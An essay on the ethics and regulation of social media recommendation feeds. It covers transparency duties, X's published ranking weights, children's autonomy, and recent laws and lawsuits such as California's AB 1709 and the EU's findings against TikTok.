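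Lazar thinks such power needs more than good results to justify it. Those who hold it must follow clear rules, treat like cases alike and answer to challenges. They must also have the right to hold it, which for governing power comes from democratic authorisation. Neither requirement is met if nobody can check. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter wardens by a secret draw and keeps no record. When one of them tells you to pick up litter, you can't distinguish her from a busybody, so the town has failed to give her any authority over you.

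Suppose a platform demotes a trade union's posts in the week before a strike ballot. A reader who finds the union tedious may be happier with her feed and might have no complaint as an individual, but everyone whose public debate takes place on that platform has grounds for complaint. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* defends a right held by the individuals affected by decisions, and Lazar considers this compatible with his own argument.

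On Lazar's view, a good explanation gives the public enough information for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether the system as a whole follows acceptable rules. A line of text under every post would do little to help with that. Lazar says the public doesn't need the technical details of the model. For a feed, the explanation would include who chose the weights and what they were trying to achieve. *Agentic AI* (2026), for example, cites a report that YouTube designed some of its safety measures to limit their effect on watch time. Citizens can judge those priorities without knowing any mathematics.

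One objection is that results matter more than explanations. Most patients would prefer a drug that works for unknown reasons to a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has three advantages. Trials can show that the drug works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Platforms could run such trials, and some have. But the interests of a company that sells attention don't fully match those of its users, so they have less reason to believe it when it says the feed is good for them than patients have to believe a doctor.

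One can also reasonably ask whether ranking posts is governing or is more like arranging a shop window. Lazar answers that the demands grow with the stakes. A recipe site owes the public very little, while a platform where much of a country follows an election owes it a lot. But for the large platform, the argument supports more than a duty to explain. Even if it explained its feed perfectly, such a platform would still lack authorisation, because nobody voted for the people who run it.

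### Could the company defend it openly?

The publicity test is a common way for a company to decide which of its practices it needs to worry about. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein take from the philosopher John Rawls the principle that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. Under this test, a company may use a feed to steer users only if it could openly defend doing so to them.

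Imagine a video app that halves the score of every video about dieting and tells nobody. Whether it passes depends on the company's reason:

- It may fear that long runs of such videos make eating disorders worse, and be unable to tell which viewers are at risk. It could say this to its users. Some dieters would be annoyed, but they could still find the videos by searching.
- It may want to please a snack manufacturer that advertises on the app. It could hardly say this to the dieters, so the same change to the same videos fails.
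- It may demote the videos only for viewers whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder. It could defend the general policy in public, but a message saying "we think you may be ill" could frighten someone, and could be wrong. The company could announce the policy to everyone and give each viewer a switch, without telling anyone what it has inferred about them.

The company itself judges whether users would accept a policy if they heard the reasons for it, and executives easily convince themselves that users would. A company that is sure of its defence can show it by announcing the policy. If it hesitates, that is probably a sign that users would object. Some details should stay secret, such as the exact cut-offs in a spam filter, but the company can still say that it filters spam.

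According to Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) in *Warning*, the British House of Lords concluded in a 2011 report on behaviour change that governments should ideally disclose each nudge directly, but that it was adequate if a perceptive person could notice it. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level meets this standard, because anyone can see where the fruit is. But even a perceptive user can't see that a video is missing from their feed, so quietly demoting videos is harder to excuse than most nudges.

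The report settled for less partly out of concern that full disclosure would stop nudges from working. The philosopher Luc Bovens had likewise written that defaults "typically work best in the dark". Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with a form on which people say what medical treatment they would want near death. The answers were already filled in to favour either comfort or a longer life, but participants could change them. Some participants learned about the defaults before completing the form, and others learned afterwards. Everyone then filled in a blank version. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

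| When people learned about the default | Comfort was the default | Longer life was the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| After choosing, then chose again on a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The warning weakened the default's effect, but more than half of it remained. The participants were graduates of one university and readers of the *New York Times*, and their choices were hypothetical. Among those warned in advance, the effect was statistically significant for the average across treatments and for dialysis, but not for the other four treatments. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that demoting diet videos works only if the company keeps it secret.

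The same finding gives reason to doubt that disclosure will protect users. In research that the American Marketing Association summarises, people who were told in advance why someone had set a default thought that person's choice more ethical and were more willing to deal with them again. This held even when the motive was to "put some money in his own pocket". But the default influenced people's decisions as much as it did without the disclosure. If feeds work similarly, a company could gain some trust by admitting that it ranks for profit and lose hardly any influence over users.

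### What European law requires

The European Union has made part of this a legal duty. Article 27 of its Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms that use recommender systems to set out the systems' "main parameters" in their terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language" (text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Platforms must explain why the system suggests certain information, giving at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also list any options users have to change the parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily from the place where they see the ranked items.

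The duty is fairly light. The law firm Freshfields points out that platforms need not list every parameter, and the article doesn't require numerical weights. Platforms also have to explain only how the system works in general. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) contrasts this with Article 26, under which a platform must give the main factors that decided who would see each advertisement. The nurse is therefore entitled to know why she sees an advertisement for a mattress, but not why she sees a video about sleeping pills. If a platform demotes a diet video for breaking its rules, Article 17 entitles the creator, but not the viewers, to a reason.

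Article 27 requires platforms to disclose their ranking criteria, but these can leave the purpose of the ranking unclear. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen objectives that can lead a platform's recommendations to differ from independent advice, some commercial and others concerned with influence, welfare or integrity. Two shops could both truthfully say that they rank by purchase history, ratings and price, even if only one favours its own brand. *Agentic AI* cites a 2021 audit that found Amazon's recommendations favoured the company's own products over comparable ones.

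It is hard to tell how well platforms comply. *Agentic AI* reports that early audits, including one from 2025, found significant gaps between the ranking criteria that platforms document and what outside researchers can observe. The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined how auditors in the first round, covering August 2023 to June 2024, checked that users can change how the system ranks content.

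YouTube's auditors wrote that they had compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and found that the settings influenced the main parameters, but they didn't say by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors confirmed in two nearly identical reports that the option existed and was easy to reach. TikTok's auditors said they lacked the evidence to tell whether the settings had worked throughout the period. They were the most open about what they couldn't check, and TikTok was the only one of these platforms to receive a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and later audits may be better, but these provide little evidence about whether platforms describe their rankings accurately.

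Some descriptions of how a feed is chosen are false. In a study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to test accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on such explanations would be using the platform's own incorrect information to check it.

### What X's code reveals

X has disclosed much more than Article 27 requires, but inconsistently. In 2023 it disclosed how it weighted different interactions, with one reply counting as much as 27 retweets. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reports that X left the weights out of its January 2026 release "for security reasons". The code it released in May did not compile because whole files were missing, including the one with the weights, as the developer Björn Roberg reports in *xAI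 open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*. X published the weights in August.

The August figures let readers work out things that they couldn't learn from any general description. One example uses the two posts from the start, the friend's about a parking fine and the stranger's about a football club. It keeps the same predicted chances of a like and a comment, counts comments as replies, assumes that the friends follow each other, and ignores all other predictions.

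| Rules applied | Friend's post | Stranger's post |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Also the bonus of 15 for replies to friends | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Also the 25% cut for accounts the user doesn't follow | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The friend's post comes first only because two special rules both apply. A statement that X considers "replies and the accounts you follow" would be true whether or not those rules existed. Anyone with the code can find the rules, ask what they are for and argue that the bonus should be larger.

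Nobody can tell from the code why the model gives this user a 5% chance of replying to the stranger, because X leaves that estimate entirely to what the model has learned. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argues that this makes bias harder to see than before. In his account, readers of earlier versions could see a preference for Elon Musk's posts written into the code. Now a model can learn that anger attracts replies and favour angry posts, even if no line of code mentions anger. The only way to find out whether it does is to study what the system shows people, as the audit of Twitter did.

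Readers also can't tell whether the published code is the code that X runs. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Their findings would be more useful than another code release.

### Can an honest explanation be short?

If even a company's engineers can't follow how its model reaches a prediction, any simple reason it gives users may be a fiction, like TikTok's comments. This is a serious objection to explaining predictions, but the last step of the ranking is simple addition, which a company can explain truthfully. More than nine-tenths of the stranger's score (0.25 of 0.27, before the cut) comes from the predicted reply. The explanation "We are showing you this mainly because you might reply" is therefore short and accurate, though less flattering than "because you like football".

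To explain the prediction itself, the company can experiment on its model. Milano and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wouldn't have been recommended dog food if she hadn't looked at dog collars. A company can test such a claim by deleting the collars from her history and running the model again. Sometimes no single deletion will make a difference, because the prediction depends on thousands of small clues. The honest explanation is then that the company doesn't know, and users who are often told this learn that the system's predictions are hard to explain.

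Another worry is that people who know the rules will exploit them. Two weeks after the August release, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, explained to musicians and marketers what the code meant for promoting music. But secrecy doesn't stop this, since creators can learn what works by trial and error, and those with money can hire help. Marijn Sax and Hao Wang, in a 2025 article summarised by Internet Policy Review's *News and Research articles on Algorithmic transparency*, describe gaming the system as a service that people sell, which raises questions of equality. Publication gives small creators the same information as large ones. It may still increase the total amount of gaming, so there is a case for showing the details of spam and abuse filters only to regulators. The case for hiding the main weights is weaker, because X withheld them on security grounds and then published them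 seven months later.

Few users will read any explanation of how their feed is chosen. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman argue that any assessment of a disclosure rule should count the time it takes people and the attention it draws from other information. How much the lack of readers matters depends on the purpose of the disclosure. Agreeing to a long policy that few people read hardly counts as consent, which is why Facebook's defence failed to convince people. Milano and colleagues add that relying on users to protect themselves gives the best protection to those who understand the technology best. Public accountability needs far fewer readers. When readers misunderstood the weight X gives to reports, a single blogger who understood the formula could correct them. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) likewise stresses transparency towards oversight bodies, which can study risks that no user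 could see from her own feed.

### When the explanation is the manipulation

Explanations can also influence people. Milano and colleagues note that telling users an item is popular can make it more desirable, so that more people choose it and the system recommends it more. In *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022), Hao Wang argues that because people know what raises their FICO score, which most American lenders use, they come to see prompt payment as the mark of a responsible person and stop asking whether the scoring is fair. Creators who learn that replies count for ten times as much as likes might similarly come to believe that a good post is one that provokes replies.

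Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, agrees with Wang that transparency can be manipulative but disagrees about why. He argues that if a scoring system is unfair, the unfairness lies in the system, and people would hardly be better off not knowing how it works. On his own account, whether an explanation is manipulative depends on whether the company chose that way of explaining in order to show people reasons. An accurate explanation can therefore be manipulative, while an honest attempt to explain is not, even if it confuses everybody.

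Suppose the nurse's app could caption the next video of a quarrel with either "People like you enjoyed this" or "You have watched 14 videos like this since you got home", and both were true. The second would help her decide whether to keep watching. If the company tests both and keeps the first because it makes people watch longer, it is manipulating her, even though the caption is true.

Klenk's account may be too broad. It suggests that a company that copies out a legal formula merely to satisfy a regulator could be manipulating its users, when it seems more natural to say that the company is wasting their time. Ulrik Franke worries that such a view could be used to justify authoritarian regulation. Klenk replies that Franke hasn't shown this to be true of the account, though Klenk shares his concern about illegitimate moralising.

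Companies test their labels, and a regulator could check the records to see which result decided the choice. If a company picked the label that kept people watching, it was not choosing it to inform them. It could instead pick the label that leaves users best able to predict what the feed will show them next, or to change it.

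## How does the answer change when the user is a child?

A truthful label helps only a user who can weigh it and act on it. A six-year-old can't read one, and a 13-year-old may understand it and still keep scrolling. The objections to overriding users are also weaker when the user is a child, because those objections rest on an adult's right to run her own life, and few people think a young child has that right in full.

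### Why adults may overrule children

Mill exempted children from his ban on paternalism because he thought they needed protection from their own actions as well as from other people. Many adults also choose badly, and Mill would not have let anyone govern them for that reason, so bad choices alone do not justify the exemption. Francis Schrag's *The Child in the Moral Order* (1977) illustrates the problem by describing humans, under the name "Namuh", as a society in which one class, adults, rules another, children.

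Schapiro (1999) asked in *What is a child?* what could justify treating someone "as if her life is not quite her own to lead". Schapiro's later article, *Childhood and Personhood*, separates two answers that people often confuse. One is that children make poor choices. Howard Cohen, who argues for equal rights for children, is unconvinced. An adult who can't understand a contract can hire an adviser without having to follow the advice, and Cohen thinks children should have advisers on the same terms.

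Schapiro prefers the answer that a child's choices are not yet fully her own. If a friend with severe depression were about to resign from a job she normally enjoys, you might feel entitled to trick her into spending the day elsewhere, because the decision seems to come from the illness. Depression can stop someone from being herself, and Schapiro thinks a child has yet to become herself. A child starts life as something like what Frankfurt calls a wanton, and only gradually develops a point of view from which to accept or reject her own desires.

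Until then, adults treat a child's wishes as proposals that need their approval. A father may let his two-year-old choose her pyjamas, but if she insists on thin ones on a cold night, he will overrule her. If he overruled his wife like this, she would rightly complain that he was treating her like a child.

PLATO's *what is a child*, a commentary on the 1999 article, objects that some people over 21 lack this settled point of view and some people under 17 have it. Schapiro can answer that she is justifying a general practice, which has to draw a line somewhere. Once adults have authority over children in general, she says, they should decide which freedoms to grant by asking what children can handle. This answer is reasonable, but the closer someone is to 18, the less it explains why their wishes should need anyone's approval.

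Schapiro also limits how adults may use their authority over a child. Without that authority, the child would be governed by her impulses, so adults must guide her better than those impulses would. They must protect her interests and help her become able to govern herself, so they may not keep her dependent, even out of kindness. As far as possible, they should also act on principles she could one day adopt. A feed that maximises watch time guides her no better than her impulses would, because it shows her whatever they respond to most.

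### What a feed does to an open future

Joel Feinberg proposed another limit in 1980, the child's right to an open future. Millum (2014) explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg thought adults hold some rights in trust for children who can't use them yet. A two-month-old can't walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so later. In the same way, parents can close off choices about religion or work before a child is old enough to make them.

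A feed that learns a 13-year-old's tastes could close off choices less visibly. Suppose it starts by showing her equal numbers of dance and astronomy videos. She opens 50% of the dance videos and 40% of the astronomy ones, and each week the system divides the feed in proportion to what she opened the week before. The ratio of dance to astronomy videos then grows by a quarter every week, even though her tastes never change.

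| Time | Dance videos a day | Astronomy videos a day |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
| After 5 weeks | 75 | 25 |
| After 10 weeks | 90 | 10 |
| After 20 weeks | 99 | 1 |

If she then came to prefer astronomy and opened 60% of those videos, the feed would take about six months to return to an even split. She would also have to develop that preference while seeing one astronomy video a day. A real system may keep testing other subjects, which would slow the narrowing. But Revealing Reality's *The value of childhood* describes the same loop on real platforms, where what a child sees shapes her engagement, which shapes what she sees next.

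The opposite reading is that feeds introduce children to things that family and school don't offer. If nobody around this girl mentions astronomy, one video a day is more than she would otherwise get. One child told a United Nations committee that digital technology "introduced me to major aspects of how I identify myself". Both readings can be true of the same girl, because the feed shows her a narrower range of subjects than a balanced feed would, but a wider range than she would see without any feed.

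Which comparison matters depends on how open a future has to be. Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should grow up "with as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible". Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, shows that this demands too much. By that standard, a mother would violate her son's rights if she took a good job in another city and his new school offered no music lessons and one fewer language. A right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible, but Feinberg's argument doesn't show which options belong in it. Millum concludes that a right to an open future adds nothing to the child's interests and her other, uncontroversial rights.

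Feinberg's right is also hard to apply to feeds because the girl can still search for astronomy, and the feed mainly changes whether she wants to. Millum points out that an adult's right to autonomy doesn't forbid other people to influence his preferences. It is acceptable to put someone off whisky by explaining the risk of cancer, but not by hypnotising him without his consent. Feinberg's right protects the rights children will have as adults, so it can't forbid all shaping of their preferences either. Whether the influence is acceptable depends on the method, as it does for adults.

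A feed can close off options more directly by taking up time. Some skills are very hard to acquire after childhood, and a girl who spends her evenings scrolling instead of practising the violin loses the chance to learn one of them, whatever the videos are about. The number of hours may therefore matter more for a child's future than the mix of subjects.

### Why a child's clicks and requests are weaker evidence

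Under the two-minds model, we judge a user's clicks by what her reflective self wants. If Schapiro is right, a young child's reflective self is still forming, so it can't yet provide a firm standard. When a six-year-old watches forty videos of people unwrapping toys, we learn little except that the videos hold her attention. Allcott and colleagues' estimate of overuse relied partly on adults who foresaw the problem and set limits. A child who doesn't foresee it won't ask for a limit, so we can learn nothing about her from the estimate.

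Asking children what they want has a different weakness, because what they want may be temporary. In a passage that PLATO quotes, Schapiro describes adolescents as "in search of themselves" and says that they identify with peer groups and celebrities intensely but provisionally. A 13-year-old who asks for bodybuilding videos may sincerely want them while trying out being that sort of person. A friend would notice when she had lost interest, but a system that treats her request as a lasting fact about her makes it harder for her to move on.

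Teenagers can reflect on these profiles when someone shows them. *Interactive visualizations for adolescents to understand and challenge algorithmic profiling* (2026) describes a tool that let 27 people aged 12 to 16 explore their own data from YouTube, TikTok and Netflix. They thought critically about how algorithms had categorised their interests, and concern for their identity was a strong reason they wanted more control. The study is too small to show how most teenagers would respond, and wanting more control doesn't mean they would use it well.

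If a child grows up to be glad of what her feed showed her, her approval is weak evidence that the feed was good for her. It is even weaker evidence than an adult's approval of a shift in their preferences, because the child had fewer settled values to begin with.

### Six and sixteen

These doubts apply much more strongly to a six-year-old than to a 16-year-old. Children's rights law addresses this difference with the idea of evolving capacities, which holds that children should have more say as they gain understanding and skill. Most countries, but not the United States, have ratified the main treaty, the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* explains, the Convention makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning her. The Convention also gives children who can form their own views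 a right to express them.

In *General comment No. 25* (2021), the Committee on the Rights of the Child applies the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to the digital environment, drawing on a consultation with 709 children in 28 countries. It describes a child's best interests as a dynamic concept that depends on the context. It asks states to consider all of a child's rights together, including her rights to information, to protection from harm and to have her views given due weight, but doesn't offer a theory of welfare. A feed that protects a child from harm could therefore still fail her if it keeps her uninformed. States should also be open about the criteria they use to assess best interests.

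The Committee on the Rights of the Child adds that competence develops unevenly. A 16-year-old may judge political videos as well as her parents and still be unable to stop watching at one in the morning. A six-year-old can say that a video frightened her but can't compare two ranking systems. LaFollette's *Circumscribed Autonomy* distinguishes the autonomy children have from the autonomy adults should allow them, and denies that either is all or nothing. A teenager may need slightly more freedom than she is ready for in order to learn how to use it.

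Children can gain freedom as they mature without losing protection. The 5Rights Foundation's *UNCRC General comment No. 25 Fifth Anniversary Joint Letter* (2026) urges states to protect everyone under 18 while recognising their evolving capacities. But to match its feed to each child's capacities, a company would have to monitor the child closely, and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants companies to collect as little data about children as they can. Age bands require much less data, though they treat some mature 13-year-olds as younger than they are.

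### The child, parents, the platform or the state?

Cohen proposes letting a child decide what her feed is for, with advice if she wants it. The best argument for this is that she knows things about her life that nobody else does, and that she learns to make decisions through practice. But an ordinary feed's ranking system treats her clicks as decisions, so leaving the choice to her would remove her parents' control and leave the company's in place. Cohen's proposal needs a feed that follows deliberate requests and gives honest advice, and a six-year-old would still need someone to set it up.

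Parents usually know their child well, are committed to her for many years, and bear many of the consequences if things go wrong. Leaving the decision to them also avoids imposing one idea of a good childhood on families that differ. But their authority still needs a justification, because the same relationship between adults would count as oppression, as Robert Noggle's *Special Agents* points out. Peter Vallentyne argues in *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) that parents' rights depend on the child's best interest and are much narrower than people think. Parents also can't check 400 videos a day, the typical number on the Chinese platform that sent bedtime reminders.

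The hardest case for parental control is a teenager whose parents would block the help he seeks, such as a 15-year-old who thinks he is gay and whose parents would throw him out if they knew. The Committee on the Rights of the Child warns that monitoring software can keep a child from reaching a helpline, and that privacy may be vital when parents are a threat. It says that online counselling services should not require parental consent, and that parents' monitoring should be proportionate and fit the child's capacities.

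Parents can reply that the same privacy hides a girl who is learning from her feed to starve herself, and that they would help her if they knew. No single rule about what parents may see is best for both teenagers. A partial solution is to let every teenager reach trained counsellors in private, while parents of younger ones could limit the hours and block videos from strangers. The Committee's exemption suits this solution because it covers counselling services, not every account that offers support. The Committee also wants those services to meet high standards. The boy might still lose what he most wants, ordinary videos by other gay teenagers. If his app did recommend them on a screen his parents could see, the recommendations might reveal that he is gay.

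A platform can notice what parents miss, because it has records of what many other teenagers watched after their first dieting video. It is also the only one of the four that can change the ranking directly, and it can do so at once, even for a child whose parents pay no attention. But it has to watch children closely to learn this, and it usually earns more when they stay longer. The Committee asks states to ban the profiling of children for commercial purposes. That passage is about advertising and marketing, but it could arguably also cover a feed that uses a child's profile to keep her watching advertisements. Smith and de Villiers-Botha, in *Hey, Google, Leave Those Kids Alone*, oppose "hypernudging" children, which means steering them with nudges that a system keeps adjusting using data about them. By Schapiro's standard, a company would also have to want the child to need it less.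 So a platform may be well placed to carry out a duty to children, but that doesn't make it a good judge of what the duty is.

The state can solve a problem that individual families can't. A parent who keeps a daughter off an app that all her friends use may cut her off from them, so parents may each give in even if they would all prefer a calmer feed. A rule that binds every company removes this pressure and also protects children whose parents are careless. But any general rule will suit some children badly, and a government that decides what is good for minors may decide that they should learn nothing about homosexuality. A gay boy with hostile parents might find help online, but not if the law had removed it from every feed. Mill had a similar fear about schools. He wanted the state to ensure that every child was educated, but thought that it would make people alike if it also ran all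 the schools.

These objections suggest dividing the decision. The state has the best claim to forbid aims that harm children, such as maximising the time they spend on the platform, and parents have the best claim to set a young child's daily routine. As the child grows, she should take over choosing the subjects and, later, setting the limits. The platform would carry out these decisions and let outsiders check the results.

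### Does a feed built to educate avoid the problem?

Hales and Hawkins (2026), in *Personalization and Youth Online*, compare two systems that learn from a child's behaviour. A learning app records which lessons she has finished so that it can choose her next exercise, while a social media app records every scroll and pause to keep her on the app. The two can collect data in the same way but for different purposes. Hales and Hawkins also note that because children are still developing, they may benefit more than adults from personalised teaching, but are also easier to harm.

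The learning app still shapes the child, even if its purpose is better. Feinberg's ideal was that a neutral state would let "the largest and most random possible assortment of influences" work on her. But children need some deliberate shaping, and Millum notes that most people would criticise parents who didn't try to influence their child's moral sense. The Committee on the Rights of the Child goes too far when it says that states should ensure automated systems are not used to influence children's behaviour or emotions. Read literally, this would forbid an app that encourages a child to practise fractions. The Committee probably means manipulation, which it discusses in the same paragraph.

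An educational feed can also maximise the wrong thing. Suppose a child finishes nine out of ten lessons if given easy ones and can solve one new problem a month later, but finishes five out of ten if given hard ones and can solve four. A system that counts finished lessons will give her the easy ones, even though she learns more from the hard ones. Even a system that measured learning correctly would need to leave room for fun. The children's rights committee regards play as essential to children's development, and children have told it they worry that adults don't understand the importance of playing online.

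A government or a church could run a feed and call it educational, so we need a way to distinguish teaching from indoctrination. One test is whether the designers would accept a child's decision to reject what they wanted her to believe, if she understood their reasons. Another is whether the feed gives her less guidance as she becomes able to manage without it.

### An aim for a minor's feed

A defensible aim is for the child to be safe and enjoy herself now, while becoming steadily more able to run her own life, including her use of the feed. In practice, this could mean very different things at six and sixteen:

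| Decision | At 6 | At 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Which subjects the feed covers | Adults choose a varied collection and she picks from it | She chooses, and the feed regularly offers something else |
| How much her clicks count | Very little | Less than her deliberate requests |
| When a session ends | At a time her parents set | At a limit that is on by default and that she can change |
| What her parents can see | What she watches | At most, how long she spends |
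| What happens to old interests | The system regularly forgets them | She can see them and delete them |

Offering something else can make a large difference. If the system reserved a fifth of the 13-year-old's feed for astronomy, the subject she watched less, she would get 20 astronomy videos a day instead of one.

Schapiro could accept most of this table, but Cohen would reject the column for six-year-olds because it imposes help instead of offering it. They would disagree less about 16-year-olds, who would make most decisions themselves. Agreement is harder when a child's growing independence conflicts with her parents' way of life.

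Suppose a 14-year-old from a devout family lingers on videos by people who have left their faith. Feinberg expected parents to pass on their values but also wanted children to keep their options open, so the right he described could support either showing her more of these videos or withholding them. Millum would ask what is in her interests, but her parents and the people in the videos disagree about that. The Committee would give her views more weight than when she was six, but it doesn't say how much. The company acts against her parents' wishes if it recommends more of the videos because she lingered for a few seconds, and it takes her parents' side if it leaves such videos out before she has asked any questions.

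## What limits have lawmakers set on feeds for minors, and are they justified?

In California, a 14-year-old will soon be unable to have a personalised feed on Instagram even if she and her parents agree that she should. On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law known as AB 1709, which forbids social media platforms to give anyone under 16 a personalised feed or videos that start on their own. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it first. Other rules leave more of the decision to parents or platforms:

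| Rule | Ages | What happens to the ranking | Who can lift the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 976 (2024) | Under 18 | It may not use data about the child | A parent |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) | Under 18 | It may not use data about the child | A parent |
| California's AB 1709 (2026) | Under 16 | It may not use data about the child, and autoplay is off | Nobody |
| EU guidelines on minors (2025) | Under 18 | It should give deliberate choices more weight than clicks and watch time | The platform, if it protects minors as well in another way |
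| China's youth modes | Under 18, with limits that vary by age | It draws on a selected pool and stops after a set time | Usually a parent |

New York's rules take effect in January 2027. The EU guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission uses them to judge whether platforms meet their legal duty to keep minors safe. In China, the video app Douyin put users under 14 into a youth mode in 2021. The mode offered content such as science experiments and museum exhibitions, limited use to 40 minutes a day, and blocked it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

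SB 976 has been in the courts since 2024. Meta, Google and TikTok each sued over it in November 2025. A federal judge refused to block it in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*) and refused again soon afterwards. The dispute is now before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

### What counts as an addictive feed

SB 976 restricts "addictive" feeds, but a feed can count as addictive without proof that it addicts anyone. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, a feed is addictive if the platform selects or orders other users' posts based even partly on information about the user or her device. The exceptions include posts from accounts she has asked to see, results for search terms that the platform doesn't store with her profile, and the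 next item in a series by the same creator.

Take the 13-year-old whose feed drifted from astronomy to dance. On a plain reading of the definition, a platform without her parents' consent would face these limits:

| What the platform might show her | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The newest videos from accounts she follows | Yes |
| Results when she searches for "astronomy" | Yes, if it doesn't keep the search linked to her |
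| The day's most-watched videos, in the same order for everyone | Yes |
| More astronomy because she lingered on a video of an eclipse | No |
| More astronomy every day because she picked the subject in her settings | Apparently not |
| Fewer dieting videos because she has just watched twenty | Apparently not |

The definition restricts what data a platform can use to rank posts, but not what it can optimize the ranking for. A platform could still rank posts by how many replies they provoke, as long as every child got the same list. It could not easily act on a child's lasting request to see posts about a subject, although such a request is better evidence of what she wants than her clicks are. The EU guidelines, by contrast, encourage platforms to rely on such requests.

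The April 2026 version of AB 1709 used almost the same definition but barred under-16s from having accounts on platforms with such feeds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, warned in *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026) that the ban would probably fail to protect children and that courts would strike it down. The bill's author then agreed to let children keep accounts without the forbidden features. The signed law names two, personalised recommendations and autoplay, and the state's Attorney General can add more, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Sues California Attorney General Bonta Over AB 1709* (2026). Platforms face penalties of up to $50,000 per child for knowing violations and $25,000 for negligent ones.

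### Europe's findings against TikTok

European law instead requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own designs, under the Digital Services Act. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced its provisional view that TikTok had done neither properly (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

The Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender system. It argued that these features feed the urge to keep scrolling by constantly rewarding users with something new, and put the brain into "autopilot mode". In the two-minds model, the features raise p, the chance that a user continues to the next item without deciding to. The Commission also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people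 open it.

TikTok already had time limits and parental controls, but the Commission considered the limits too easy to dismiss and thought the controls demanded too much time and skill from parents. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system. This reasoning applies most strongly to infinite scroll and autoplay, because removing them gives users a moment to decide whether to stop and doesn't limit what they can watch.

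The findings of 6 November 2026 concern the recommendations themselves. According to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026), the Commission told TikTok to change the feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" that risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. Each video someone watches makes similar ones more likely to follow. The 13-year-old's feed narrowed towards dance in this way, and a feed would narrow towards extreme dieting by the same arithmetic. Personalisation is the alleged cause here, because a list that is the same for everyone can't narrow in response to one child.

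TikTok rejected both the February and November findings, calling the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate", and neither set is final. The arithmetic shows only that a feed could narrow in this way. Whether TikTok's feed does depends on how often its system tries out other subjects, which the company's records should show.

In July the Commission had also objected to how TikTok treats minors who post videos. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that TikTok can recommend public videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any of its users. The Commission fears that these teenagers will be bullied or contacted by predators, and that their videos will follow them into adulthood. It wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos through the For You feed. A 16-year-old guitarist would then reach far fewer strangers who might like her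 music. That loss matters, but the danger from strangers doesn't depend on whether a feed is addictive, so this proposal can be right even if the Commission's other objections are wrong.

### The American trials

US juries have also judged these designs. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child, and awarded her a total of $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, in a case mainly about the sexual exploitation of children and what Meta had told the public about safety. Ortutay (2026) reported in *A school district’s lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs* that Meta settled a Kentucky school district's claim for those costs in May, shortly before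 trial.

The largest case opened in Oakland on 18 August and ended in its second week. Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years to settle the claims of 51 states and territories, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Another $5 billion depends on whether other large companies adopt comparable protections. Claims by injured people and school districts remain open.

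Meta also agreed to change its apps, subject to the court's approval. Users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift, and a default block between midnight and 6 a.m. EPIC adds that teenagers will be able to switch to a chronological feed and turn off autoplay, and that parents can make either setting the default. The settlement therefore keeps the personalised feed unless a family changes it, while AB 1709 removes that feed but sets no time limit.

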